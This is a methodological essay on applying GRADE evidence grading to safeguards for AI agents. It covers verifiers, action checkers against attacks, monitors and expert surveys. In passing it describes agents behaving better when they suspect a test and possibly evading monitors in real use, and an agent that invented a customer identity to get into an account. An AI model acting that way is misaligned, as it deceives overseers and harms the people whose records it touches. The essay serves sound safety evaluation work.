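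Deciding how large an effect must be to matter is a value judgment. In medicine, Guyatt and colleagues want it to reflect patients' values. For agents, the people to consult are those who would bear the harm, such as customers whose records an agent might delete, and the company that pays for the safeguard. Reviewers who don't want to make that judgment can use "no effect" as the threshold and let the panel that writes the recommendation decide what size of effect matters. Either way, reviewers should set the threshold before seeing the results so that they can't pick the one that earns the better grade.

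### Surrogate outcomes and the "verifier tax"

Reviewers comparing two procedures for a narrowed heart valve wanted to know about patients' long-term symptoms, but the trials had measured only a surrogate, the area of the valve at 30 months. Guyatt and colleagues advise naming the important outcome in the question anyway, then lowering certainty more the less likely that outcome is to change with the surrogate. Certainty may drop one level when the surrogate is bone density, which is a fairly good guide to fractures, and drops two when it is a measure of calcium and phosphate metabolism, which is a much poorer guide.

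For a safeguard that blocks actions, the obvious surrogate is the share of unsafe actions it blocks. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured this and also recorded how whole tasks ended. They used tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model played the customer. The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three set-ups:

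- In the baseline, the model's actions took effect immediately.
- In Triad, the model first made a plan, then proposed an action, then acted as a verifier that could reject the proposal on general grounds.
- Triad-Safety was the same, except that the verifier also had the company's rules.

The agent could revise its proposal after a rejection, but the third attempt went through even if the verifier rejected it. Each combination ran three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

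An episode was a success if the final database matched the correct one. It contained a violation if the agent changed data before verifying the customer's identity, made an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, or invented information such as a customer number. The safe success rate is the share of all episodes that succeeded without any violation:

safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

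Here n is the number of episodes, and success and violation are each 1 or 0 for episode i. Sah and colleagues call the remaining successes unsafe.

The verifier intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, yet the safe success rate was below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, set-up and domain. The comparison with the baseline does not support the conclusion that blocking unsafe actions ruins an agent's usefulness.

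| Model and domain | All successes, baseline → Triad-Safety | Safe successes | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.0% → 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

The agents did poorly on usefulness with or without a verifier. Overall success changed by less than 4 points in every row, and safe success never fell. The clear drawback was that the set-ups with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. Some of the extra tokens went on planning, which the baseline also lacked.

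The evidence on harm is weaker than a reader might infer from the 94.1%. That figure comes only from GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain, and it counts proposals, so an agent that made the same forbidden proposal three times could add three interceptions before the action went through. In the same setting, unsafe successes fell only from 21.2% to 20.9%. Most violations there were invented identifiers. In one baseline episode, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, got into an account, and received full marks for the task.

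But counting unsafe successes also misses some harm, because it leaves out episodes in which the agent broke a rule and failed the task. Sah and colleagues report violations for each model and domain but do not split them by set-up, so readers cannot calculate how many violations the verifier prevented, and the study cannot show whether blocking works. A violation is also a surrogate for harm, since not every skipped confirmation harms a customer.

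A claim that names no comparison can let graders overlook the baseline. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) graded the claim "Enforcement reduces SSR" (safe success rate) as very low certainty. If the claim had included "compared with the same agents without a verifier", the graders would have had to look at the baseline, where the safe success rate was equal or lower.

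A rate below 5% is not typical of newer agents on other tests either. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, reports rule-breaking separately from unfinished work. Agents broke at least one prohibition in 8.8% of 2,640 attempts at tasks with explicit prohibitions. Most failures came from incomplete work, so a single combined score would have made the agents look more dangerous than they were.

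Even task success can be a misleading measure. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of the automatic checkers for 146 tau2-bench tasks in airline and banking. On 33 tasks, the checker accepted at least one nearly correct but wrong answer. On some others, it could not distinguish a correct run from an agent doing nothing, so a safeguard that blocked every action would pass.

### "Monitor your agents", rewritten

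Suppose a panel wants to recommend one form of monitoring, in which a second model checks each action before it happens. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested two such checkers on an agent facing attackers, with 949 episodes in each condition. The strict checker blocked 78% of the agent's calls and the lighter one 12%. The panel could write three claims:

1. For assistant agents that read material attackers can tamper with, the strict checker reduces successful attacks by at least 20 per 1,000 tasks, compared with no checker.
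2. For the same agents under the same conditions, the strict checker reduces completed tasks by fewer than 50 per 1,000.
3. When nobody is attacking, the strict checker reduces the number of records that these agents wrongly change or delete over three months, compared with no checker.

Attacks succeeded in 45 episodes without a checker and in 4 with the strict one. That is 43 fewer per 1,000, and the interval calculated from Ray's counts is about 29 to 57 fewer. The result clears the threshold in claim 1, but graders would still have to check the sample size because such a large effect is based on only 49 successful attacks.

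The estimate does not support Claim 2. The agent completed 25.4% of tasks without a checker and 18.0% with the strict one, a loss of 74 per 1,000 (interval roughly 37 to 111). Because this loss is above the threshold of 50, the panel would have to rate the opposite claim, that the checker reduces completed tasks by at least 50 per 1,000.

With the lighter checker, the agent completed 24.3% of tasks, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the interval for the reduction in successful attacks includes zero. Ray compared the same 389 tasks with and without this checker and found that it prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was present. A panel that counted only the prevented attacks would have greatly overrated the checker.

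Ray's counts of successful attacks provide no direct evidence for claim 3. If the panel found no other studies, it would have to report that the evidence on accidental damage is insufficient, however well the checker performed against attackers.

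## Rating the evidence down or up

Once a claim has a stated comparison and threshold, graders give the evidence a starting level and then look for reasons to lower or raise it. GRADE's rules for both steps were written with patients in mind, and some need adjusting for AI agents.

### Starting levels for agent evidence

GRADE starts non-randomised studies at low certainty because people who receive a treatment may differ from people who don't. Agent testers can largely avoid that problem by running the same model on the same tasks with and without the safeguard. Such a comparison can reasonably start at high certainty, like a randomised trial, even if the tasks weren't randomly assigned.

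The safeguard has to be the only difference between the runs being compared. If a tester compares this month's runs with last spring's, the model or its tools may also have changed in between. Guyatt and colleagues regard such historical comparisons as almost always at high risk of bias.

| Evidence | Claim | Starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent and tasks, with and without the safeguard | The safeguard reduces harm | High |
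| Companies that chose the safeguard and companies that didn't | The safeguard reduces harm | Low |
| Benchmark score with no comparison | The safeguard reduces harm | Low, and nearly always falls to very low |
| Benchmark score with no comparison | Agents fail this often on these tasks | High, for the versions tested |
| Incident reports | The safeguard reduces harm | Low, and nearly always falls to very low |
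| Complete log of every run | A harm that only the agent or the safeguard can cause happens this often | High |

The two rows on benchmark scores differ because they concern different claims. A score of 9% rule-breaking can show how often the agent broke rules on that benchmark, but not what a safeguard contributed. Core GRADE deals only with the effects of treatments, so it has no starting level for claims about how often an agent breaks rules.

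*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It reviews 2,289 studies of routing, which is how an AI system chooses the component, model or agent that handles each request. Under its methods, descriptive findings start with a high rating, and claims that one approach outperforms another start with a low one.

Incident reports usually don't count the tasks that went well. They are still the best evidence that a harm is possible, because one well-documented case is enough to show it.

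### When one group is enough

Core GRADE makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer, and lets a study without a control group give high certainty about them. The colonoscopy study that Guyatt and colleagues cite for this exception also had a complete count of harms, because it looked for every hospital admission for bleeding or perforation in the 30 days after the procedure.

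A complete log can provide high-certainty evidence about some agent harms. Suppose a company logs every action in 40,000 tasks and finds that its agent wrongly deleted 60 tables. Because the log shows that the agent was the cause, the company can be highly certain that its agent did this about 1.5 times per 1,000 tasks. A collection of incident reports would not justify the same certainty, because it includes only the failures that someone noticed and chose to report.

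However, any harm can be described as one that only an agent can cause by adding the words "by an agent". Employees also delete database tables, so for a company deciding whether to give the work to an agent, the relevant comparison is how often employees make the same mistake. Obeying instructions hidden in the code of a web page comes closer to an agent-only harm, because a person reading the page wouldn't see them.

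The exception also doesn't help answer the usual question in safety guidance, whether a safeguard reduces harm, because agents work in both groups and the harm can occur in either.

It fits the harms of safeguards much better. Only a checker can wrongly block a call, so Reddy and colleagues didn't need a control group to know what caused the 40 wrong rejections they found when auditing their baggage check. Companies could measure wrong rejections and time spent waiting for approval using their ordinary logs. They would still need a comparison to learn how many tasks failed as a result, since agents also fail tasks when nothing blocks them.

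### Reasons for rating down

**Risk of bias.** Agent tests can have flaws similar to those common in medical trials. If an AI model scores the runs and can see which ones had the safeguard, the assessor is not blinded. If the safeguard causes timeouts and testers discard the runs that timed out, the missing results make it look better than it is.

Mai and colleagues built a checklist for flaws more specific to AI research and applied it to 2,184 comparisons. They judged 38% to be at high risk of bias overall, and 48% of those on systems that divide work among agents. They rated the baseline at high risk of bias in 12% of all comparisons, mostly because the new method had an advantage such as a larger budget or more tuning. Only a quarter of the studies reported repeated runs or intervals for their main comparisons. Among studies built on pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether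 the model had already seen the test questions in training. These were studies of routing, but tests of safeguards can easily have the same flaws.

Graders must decide how many flaws put a study at high risk. Guyatt and colleagues consider a threshold of one or two flaws reasonable and a higher one questionable, and they want graders to state the number they chose. They also warn that many checklists include items that belong under indirectness or imprecision, so graders may penalise the same flaw twice.

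A bias that works against a study's conclusion is no reason to rate the evidence down. In trials of the malaria drug primaquine, clinicians knew who was taking it and would have been quicker to blame it for symptoms. The trials still found no important increase in side effects, so the lack of blinding made that conclusion more convincing. In the same way, people who approve an agent's actions probably read requests more carefully when researchers are watching. If their approval still prevented no harm, graders could be more confident that it wouldn't help in ordinary work.

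**Inconsistency.** Graders rate evidence down for differences between results only if they can't explain them. Guyatt and colleagues advise writing down possible explanations, ideally no more than three, and predicting the direction of each before looking at the results. A panel reviewing rule checks could have predicted that the checks would help less where an agent's tools already refuse forbidden changes. The results from Reddy and colleagues fit that prediction, with higher success on airline tasks and no clear change on retail tasks. If the panel found the explanation credible, it would rate the two settings separately, though it would probably want more data first because there were only eight retail tasks.

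For outcomes that either happen or don't, medical graders compare relative effects. A drug that cuts deaths by a third usually does so in both high-risk and low-risk patients, although the number of lives saved differs. The relative effects of safeguards may be less consistent. On airline tasks, rule checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini by 12.4 percentage points and that of GPT-5.2 by 10.4, which are relative gains of 42% and 17%. One pair of results is weak evidence, but graders should look at both absolute and relative effects before deciding that studies of a safeguard disagree.

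**Imprecision.** Suppose a developer reports no failures in 300 runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If p is 1%, this is about 4.9%, so an agent that fails once in every 100 tasks would pass the test about one time in 20. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is just under 1%. At that rate, a company that gives its agent 10,000 tasks a month could see about 100 failures a month.

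After n runs without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 such runs to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 1 in 10,000.

This arithmetic assumes the runs are independent. If the 300 runs were 30 tasks repeated ten times, and each task came out the same way every time, they would contain no more information than 30 runs. The upper limit would then be nearly 10%.

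Comparisons of rare failures are just as fragile. Suppose three of 300 runs fail without a safeguard and none of 300 fail with it. If the safeguard had no effect, all three failures would still fall in the group without it one time in eight.

Ray's experiment would fail the sample-size check that Guyatt and colleagues advise for large effects. Attacks succeeded in 45 of 949 episodes without a checker, and a trial would need about 4,400 episodes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction from that rate. Ray ran only 949 in each, so the rating of the strict checker's result would drop by at least one level.

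**Indirectness.** Most of the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed used fixed or sandboxed tasks, whereas agents in real use face open-ended ones. Guyatt and colleagues want graders to judge how likely such a mismatch is to change the effect before rating the evidence down. A permission setting that blocks deletions in a copy of a database will probably block them in the real one. An approval step may work much less well outside the test, because real approvers have other work to do.

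Evidence on a safeguard's drawbacks may transfer better than evidence on its benefits. Guyatt and colleagues rate evidence on a drug's side effects down by one level or not at all when it comes from patients with a different disease, because side effects tend to be similar across diseases. Likewise, the delay from having a second model check each call should be about the same in a simulation as in real use.

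The comparison can also be indirect. For example, a company might compare its new checker with an agent that has no safeguards, even though most customers already restrict permissions.

Models sometimes voice suspicion that they are being tested, which creates another mismatch between tests and real use. If a model did so in a hypothetical 90% of its test runs, that figure wouldn't show how often the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

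If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its measured rate of misconduct will be too low. Claims about how often an agent chooses to misbehave should therefore be rated at least one level lower unless the testers can show that suspicion made no difference. That may be hard to show. In the invented example, only 30 of 300 runs would be free of suspicion. Claims about honest mistakes, such as confusing two customers with the same name, are less affected because suspecting a test doesn't make a model more capable.

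When a study compares an agent with and without a safeguard, the direction of the error is unclear. An agent that behaves well because it is being tested leaves the safeguard little to prevent, so the safeguard looks less useful than it is. But an agent might also respect a monitor during a test and try to evade it in real use, which would make the monitor look more useful than it is. Graders should count this problem once, under indirectness, and not again as a risk of bias.

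**Publication bias.** Developers often test their own safeguards and decide whether to publish the results. In medicine, similar control has distorted the published evidence. Published trials of the antidepressant reboxetine overstated its benefit over placebo by as much as 115%. Of 400 randomly chosen registered trials, 118 had no public results four years after completion, and results from commercially funded trials were less likely to be published or took longer to appear.

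Researchers found those gaps using trial registers and unpublished company data, but graders of agent evidence usually have neither. Statistical checks for missing studies need at least ten studies, and few claims about agent safeguards have that many.

AI research shows signs of the same bias. Mai and colleagues found that 78.8% of papers with a named journal or conference reported better quality than their baseline, compared with 73.5% of preprints. The gap is small, but it remained after adjustment for year and type of system. Nearly half of all the papers reported at least one worse or mixed outcome, so authors do publish some unfavorable results, but nobody can count the studies they never released.

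Core GRADE's rule of thumb is easy to apply to AI safeguards. Graders should consider rating down the evidence if all the tests of a safeguard are small and its developer ran most of them. A large test gives much less cause for suspicion if the developer published the plan in advance and then all the results.

### Reasons for rating up

To rate evidence up for a large effect, Core GRADE uses cut-offs of a relative risk below 0.5 for one level and below 0.2 for two. These cut-offs come from modelling studies of hidden differences between groups of patients.

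Agents may differ from one another more than patients do. Without any rule checks, GPT-5.2 completed 61.2% of airline tasks and GPT-4o mini 29.6%, so the choice of model alone doubled the success rate. If companies that restrict permissions also tend to buy better models, a relative risk of 0.5 could be due entirely to the models. When comparing companies, it would be safer to rate evidence up only if the effect is well beyond the medical cut-offs or the companies use the same model.

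A relationship between dose and effect needs similar care. Even if incidents rise steadily with the number of tools an agent can use, restricting tools might not reduce them, because agents with more tools probably also get harder and longer tasks.

A rapid effect can strengthen the case for rating evidence up, as when adrenaline stops a severe allergic reaction. If an agent is sending the same payment every few seconds and the payments stop the moment an operator revokes its credentials, there is little doubt that revoking them stopped the payments.

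### A review that graded nine claims

Dantas and colleagues applied an adapted version of GRADE to research on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents. They searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies. They then graded nine claims, starting each at high and taking off one level for each of four problems:

- **Study limitations (L):** the researchers released no code, specification or test software, tested a single family of models, or reported no variance or confidence interval across runs.
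- **Inconsistency (I):** two or more independent studies or benchmarks gave conflicting results.
- **Indirectness (D):** the tests covered only a simulated or narrow setting that differs materially from real use.
- **Imprecision (P):** the claim had a single supporting study, too few tasks, or no confidence interval.

They treated publication bias as a limitation of every rating and did not score it.

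| Claim | Evidence | Reasons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% for safety on comprehensive benchmarks | 1 benchmark, 16 agents, 2,000 cases | P | Moderate |
| Models translate plain language into temporal logic with over 90% correct syntax | At least 4 studies | I | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language have the right meaning | 1 benchmark | L, D, P | Very low |
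| Enforcing temporal-logic rules as agents run gives 100% compliance in closed settings | 2 studies | L, D, P | Very low |
| Checks of workflow diagrams find structural defects in under a second | 1 study, 18 workflows | L, D, P | Very low |
| Probabilistic monitoring warns up to 15.84 seconds before a violation without false alarms | 1 study, 2 settings | L, D, P | Very low |
| Enforcement reduces the safe success rate | 1 study | L, D, P | Very low |
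| Self-critique improves plan quality by about 20% | 1 study | L, D, P | Very low |
| Models using Dafny, a language for provably correct programs, complete 86% of proofs | 1 study | L, D, P | Very low |

Temporal logic is a formal language for rules about the order of events, such as "verify the customer before changing the booking".

The table is more informative than anything in the official guidance on agents because it shows a reason for every rating. Dantas and colleagues also published their triggers, so others can test them.

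Their argument for starting at high is weak. They reason that a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is closer to a controlled observational study than to an uncontrolled case series. That may be true, but GRADE starts controlled observational studies at low. A high start would be easier to defend for claims that compare the same agents with and without a safeguard, but several of the nine, such as the 86% proof rate, are scores with no such comparison.

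Dantas and colleagues tell readers who would start at low rather than high to read every rating one level down, but low is two levels below high. With a low start, the two moderate claims would also fall to very low, and all nine claims would have the same rating.

The triggers can also count one fault twice. A missing confidence interval is listed under both study limitations and imprecision, so it can lower a rating by two levels. Dantas and colleagues marked down the claim about safe success for study limitations because it had no interval and rested on a single benchmark configuration, but only the missing interval is on their list of triggers. If the researchers had published an interval, the claim might have been rated higher, at low.

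The rule for rating down for imprecision also differs from Core GRADE's. Core GRADE bases its imprecision ratings mainly on the confidence interval, so one large study can be precise. The 60% safety claim lost a level for having a single source, even though a score of 60% on 2,000 cases has a confidence interval of only about 2 points on either side.

A better reason to doubt that claim is that it is in the present tense but is based on a benchmark from 2024. It may accurately describe the 16 agents in the test, but it is indirect evidence about the agents companies use now.

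The table omits a problem with the other moderate claim. When three members of the team rechecked a sample of papers, all three decided that three of the claim's four cited sources didn't meet the review's criteria, because no agent produces a plan in them. Dantas and colleagues kept the papers and acknowledge that the claim describes translation in general. By their own rule, that looks like indirectness, which would reduce the claim's rating to low.

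Readers deciding which safeguards to install will find only very low ratings in the review, because neither of the two claims it rates moderate is about whether a safeguard works.

### What to do when most claims are very low

Putting seven of the nine claims at the lowest level may be accurate. The evidence is thin, and spreading the claims across more levels to make the scheme look more helpful would mislead people. But all seven are there for the same three reasons, so neither the level nor the reasons help a reader choose between them.

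The evidence behind these recommendations differs. One of the two studies of enforcement ran the same models with and without enforcement, and found that it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evidence on workflow checks comes from one study of 18 workflows. The checks took less than a second on diagrams with up to 5,000 steps, and a repeat of the study would probably find similar times, but the finding that 27% of workflows had structural defects could change a lot with a different sample.

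Dantas and colleagues explain how the evidence for a claim could be rated higher. Researchers could release their code, fix model versions and settings, and report intervals over repeated runs. Several laboratories could run the same tasks, and tests could use more tasks in more realistic settings. These steps are useful to people planning studies, but they don't help a reader who has to choose a safeguard now.

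Mai and colleagues' ratings of eight findings were less crowded, with one at moderate, three at low and four at very low. Some of that spread comes from an inconsistency about the starting level. In their methods section, comparative claims start at low, but in the caption of their ratings table everything starts at high, and the ratings fit the caption. For example, one comparison of routing methods has two stated concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, and is rated low. If it had started at low, it would have been rated very low, like four of the other findings.

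Their more useful idea is to explain each rating in words. One finding, that a common way of coordinating agents saves computing power less often, was rated very low because it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A second, that methods which improve quality tend to save less computing power, was rated very low because it disappeared when the reviewers looked only at papers with a named journal or conference. A third, that remedies for one type of system would work in another, was rated very low because it had never been tested. From these explanations, a reader can see that the third finding needs an experiment, while the second already has evidence against it.

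Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a guide that draws on research papers and practitioners' reports, replaces the levels with four labels:

- **Strong:** a controlled comparison, validated benchmark result or similarly specific measurement of the claim itself, under stated conditions.
- **Directional:** support for a mechanism or the direction of an effect, but not for the whole recommendation or its size.
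- **Corroborating:** case reports and practitioners' accounts that make a claim plausible.
- **Null or conflicting:** a result that failed to show the expected effect or that limits another claim.

These labels reduce crowding because they describe the type of support. An account of one company's outage and an experiment on part of a safeguard might both be rated very low under GRADE, but with these labels the first is corroborating and the second is directional. Jarmak also doesn't let weak evidence add up to a better label. If five directional studies each support part of a recommendation, the recommendation as a whole remains directional.

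The labels also have drawbacks. "Null or conflicting" describes a result, while the other three describe the quality or type of evidence, so a careful experiment that finds no effect could be both strong and null. Because "strong" applies only within stated conditions, a well-run simulation can be rated strong even if it barely resembles real use. Readers who skip the conditions may think the label means high certainty about real use.

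Jarmak audited twelve items and lowered the grades of six because their sources had demonstrated a hazard or a related result, but not that the proposed remedy worked. Writers of agent guidance could easily make the same mistake. For example, the test by Google and three Singapore agencies is evidence that agents have a weakness, but not that a list of permitted websites would fix it.

A panel could keep GRADE's levels and print the main reason beside each rating. A security team could then see whether to repeat an experiment ("very low: one small simulated test") or run the first one ("very low: no test of the remedy").

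## Handling expert opinion

When nobody has tested a safeguard, a panel can ask people who have used it. Their answers may be the only information available, but they usually mix what people saw with what they concluded from it.

Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, advise panels to separate expert evidence from expert opinion. In their example, a surgeon reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of the disease. They class this report as expert evidence and the conclusion that the operation is effective as expert opinion. The report could be accurate and the opinion wrong, because many men with prostate cancer die of something else whether or not they have surgery.

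An engineer might report that agents at one company ran 5,000 tasks with an approval step and wrongly deleted two tables. A panel can ask how the engineer counted the deletions and how many occurred before the company added the approval step. If the engineer only says that approval steps work, the panel can do little more than count that opinion as a vote.

### Collecting what experts have seen

Schünemann and colleagues want panels to treat experts' observations much like research. The panel picks the questions that research can't answer, sends experts a structured form, combines the answers, judges their quality and publishes them. It normally does this before the meeting, so that nobody sways the discussion with a case the others haven't had a chance to examine.

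For a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare disease in which blood clots form in several organs at once, experts filled in a form stating how many patients they had seen and estimating how much various treatments had helped. The guideline's developers rated this evidence very low because of risk of bias and imprecision. They used it anyway because doctors had to treat these patients and would otherwise each rely on their memory of far fewer cases.

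Part of that form doesn't fit the distinction well. The number of patients is an observation, but an expert estimating how much a treatment helped has to guess what would have happened without it.

A later guideline on blood clots in children kept closer to observations. In *GRADE notes*, Mustafa, Schünemann and colleagues (2021) report that 12 of the panel's 26 questions had little or no usable evidence. For those questions, they surveyed panel members about their unpublished cases and the outcomes rather than their opinions. According to the GRADE Working Group's *Expert Evidence* (2021), the answers drew on about 12,000 cases, and at least half of the panel had no conflicts of interest. Members didn't have to check their patients' charts, so if they remembered their successes better than their failures, the large number of cases would not correct that bias.

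Experts can also supply facts about cost and feasibility. At a World Health Organization meeting, a panel had evidence that nurses got better results than doctors when freezing precancerous cells on the cervix. But in some countries junior doctors earned less than nurses, so a strong recommendation for nurses could have left poorer regions with less treatment. The panel asked members what they knew about salaries and recorded their answers. For agents, companies could report how many approval requests a reviewer handles in an hour, which benchmarks are unlikely to measure.

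### Objections to the distinction

Schünemann and colleagues concede that this approach takes time and money, and that panels might give experts' cases too much emphasis. Overall, they expect the opposite, because panels would appraise the cases as critically as they appraise research.

Other critics question the distinction itself. Frey (2019), in a reader's response to The BMJ, argued that a fact becomes evidence only in context. This is a fair point about the surgeon, because 100 patients without a death from cancer would mean a good deal after fifteen years but almost nothing after six months. A form with a field for length of follow-up would fix this.

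Forsyth (2019), in *What is opinion and what is evidence?*, contrasts the proposal with the view that the best clinicians have reliable judgment as well as knowledge. JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion*, a chapter in a manual for health research reviewers, goes further and defends opinion as legitimate evidence where research is missing. It notes that experts know about unpublished studies with negative results and about colleagues' unreported practices. A security engineer may similarly know that three companies tried a monitoring tool and dropped it. But the engineer could write this on the form, marked as second-hand, and the panel would learn more from it than from a verdict on the tool.

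Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos make the most detailed objection in *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines* (2025). They examined the methods manuals of 98 medical organisations and found that 65 mention expert opinion, mostly as a way to fill gaps in the evidence. The manuals use the term for clinical experience, indirect evidence, weak studies, reasoning from mechanism, and experience collected on structured forms. Nagavci and colleagues conclude that expert opinion is more than mere opinion, and that expert evidence is one form of it.

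This dispute is partly about what a word means, since they agree that collecting experience in a structured way makes guidelines more rigorous. But their broad definition covers both a trial in a slightly different population and a hunch, and readers of a guideline need to know which of the two they are relying on.

### How the schemes label opinion

The medical schemes handle opinion in quite different ways.

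| Scheme | Treatment of expert opinion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2009 | Lowest level of evidence, alongside reasoning from physiology, laboratory work or first principles | 5 |
| Oxford 2011 | Not a level of evidence | None |
| American cardiology | A separate category for expert consensus | C-EO |
| GRADE | Not a category of evidence, though panels need expertise to interpret evidence | None |
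| USPSTF | No substitute for a systematic review of the evidence | Probably an I grade |

In its 2009 levels of evidence, the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine limited level 5 to opinion that nobody has critically appraised. If an expert cites the studies behind an opinion and someone appraises them, the studies should therefore determine the level.

The cardiology label at least shows when only expert consensus supports a recommendation. Some other schemes don't, such as the European Society of Cardiology's, whose level C covers expert consensus, small studies, retrospective studies and registries. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* (Nagavci, Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2024) found 32 guidelines that allowed expert opinion. Half of them graded opinion at the same level as weak studies, and only one of those 16 specified which of the two supported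 each recommendation.

The same study found that 19% of the guidelines that allowed expert opinion reported checking their studies for risk of bias, compared with 78% of those that didn't mention using it. Panels that allowed opinion may have had fewer studies to check, so the gap doesn't prove that allowing it makes panels careless.

A label such as "expert opinion" can also hide better evidence than readers would expect. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* (Ponce, Alvarez-Villalobos and colleagues, 2017) examined 69 guidelines that used the term. Of their 2,390 recommendations, 907 carried the label, and for 91% of those the panel gave no reason for using it. As support, panels most often cited studies of a different question. About 40% of the labelled recommendations drew on randomised trials of this kind and 38% on observational studies. Panels did not explicitly describe any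 of the 907 as based on clinical experience alone.

Most of what these panels called opinion was indirect evidence, which GRADE has rules for rating. If a panel recommends rule checks for agents that book medical appointments, and the only test used airline bookings, the panel should cite that test and rate the evidence down for indirectness. If the panel called the recommendation expert opinion instead, readers would not learn that the test exists.

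GRADE has no label for expert opinion, but of the 52 organisations in the 2025 study that use GRADE, 22 let panels fill gaps with expert opinion. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of labels to use alongside GRADE. These sort recommendations into four classes by their main support: a direct comparison, an indirect comparison, group data with no comparison, or expert judgement. In the last class, a panel may only write "consider" and must add "based on expert judgement".

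That class includes cases collected from experts on structured forms, and the framework gives it no certainty rating. Schünemann and colleagues would rate the same cases very low. For agent safeguards, a panel could state both the rating and the source of the evidence, as in "very low: experts' reports only". The framework has not been fully tested. Its developers tried it on 30 published recommendations while they were still changing it, and they did not measure how often reviewers chose the same class.

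### Consensus as a substitute for evidence

Some medical organisations call a guideline "evidence-based" when the evidence is good and "consensus-based" when it is poor. In *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) consider this misleading because every guideline needs both evidence and consensus. Even with a good randomised trial, a panel has to agree on whether results in younger patients apply to older ones and whether the benefits outweigh the harms. When there are only case reports or clinicians' experience, the panel should still search for that evidence and assess it. Djulbegovic and Guyatt consider a guideline evidence-based when the panel's judgments are consistent with the evidence, however weak.

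If they are right, panels that see their work as consensus-based may feel freer to give firm advice on weak evidence. Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021), in *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, looked for this pattern in American guidelines on heart disease and cancer. They counted how many recommendations with low-quality evidence were strong, and how many of those strong ones met none of GRADE's criteria for an exception. An odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common under the consensus approach.

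| Recommendations with low-quality evidence | Consensus approach | Evidence approach | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease: strong | 115 of 200 (58%) | 117 of 304 (38%) | 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1) |
| Heart disease: strong, no exception applies | 111 of 200 (56%) | 95 of 304 (31%) | 2.6 (1.7 to 3.7) |
| Cancer: strong | 92 of 292 (32%) | 30 of 112 (27%) | 2.9 (1.1 to 7.8) |
| Cancer: strong, no exception applies | 72 of 292 (25%) | 10 of 112 (9%) | 5.1 (1.6 to 16.0) |

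The heart disease results support the argument fairly well. The cancer results are weaker evidence, because the percentages for strong recommendations are close and the larger odds ratio comes from a model that adjusts for differences between guidelines. Djulbegovic and Guyatt also co-wrote the study, and they judged the organisations by GRADE's criteria, which neither organisation had adopted.

Some of the recommendations that Yao and colleagues counted as unjustified look sensible. One tells doctors to calculate a patient's risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. Few people would want a trial of that advice, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate out such statements of good practice.

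Of the 115 strong consensus recommendations on heart disease, 113 favoured doing something. Writers of agent guidance probably lean the same way, because adding a safeguard to a list is easier than arguing that it isn't worth the trouble.

### Surveys of AI experts

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 specialists to judge 27 measures that AI developers could take, and 76 replied. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

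The figures below show how many respondents agreed that a measure would be effective, from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most:

- **Reporting incidents and sharing security information:** 70% to 91%
- **Assessing risks before release:** 70% to 86%
- **Independent audits before release:** 62% to 87%
- **Protecting whistleblowers:** 66% to 75%
- **Filtering inputs and outputs:** 51% to 84%

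The survey dates from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 and covers general-purpose models, not agents in particular. The measure closest to agent safety, restricting capabilities such as autonomy and tool use, was not among the eight priorities that Uuk and colleagues drew up from the answers.

Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to assume that the law required every measure, that developers carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. For many agent safeguards, such as approval by tired reviewers, the main doubt is whether they will be carried out well. Only about 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited, so the survey included few of the people most likely to have seen these measures in use.

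Uuk and colleagues collected what Schünemann and colleagues call opinions. When 87% of respondents agree that audits reduce a risk, readers still don't know how many of them have seen an audit stop a dangerous release. Researchers could reasonably use the ratings to choose which measures to test first. The written comments may be more useful to graders, because some compare incident reporting with the systems used in aviation. Graders could look up studies of those systems and rate them as indirect evidence.

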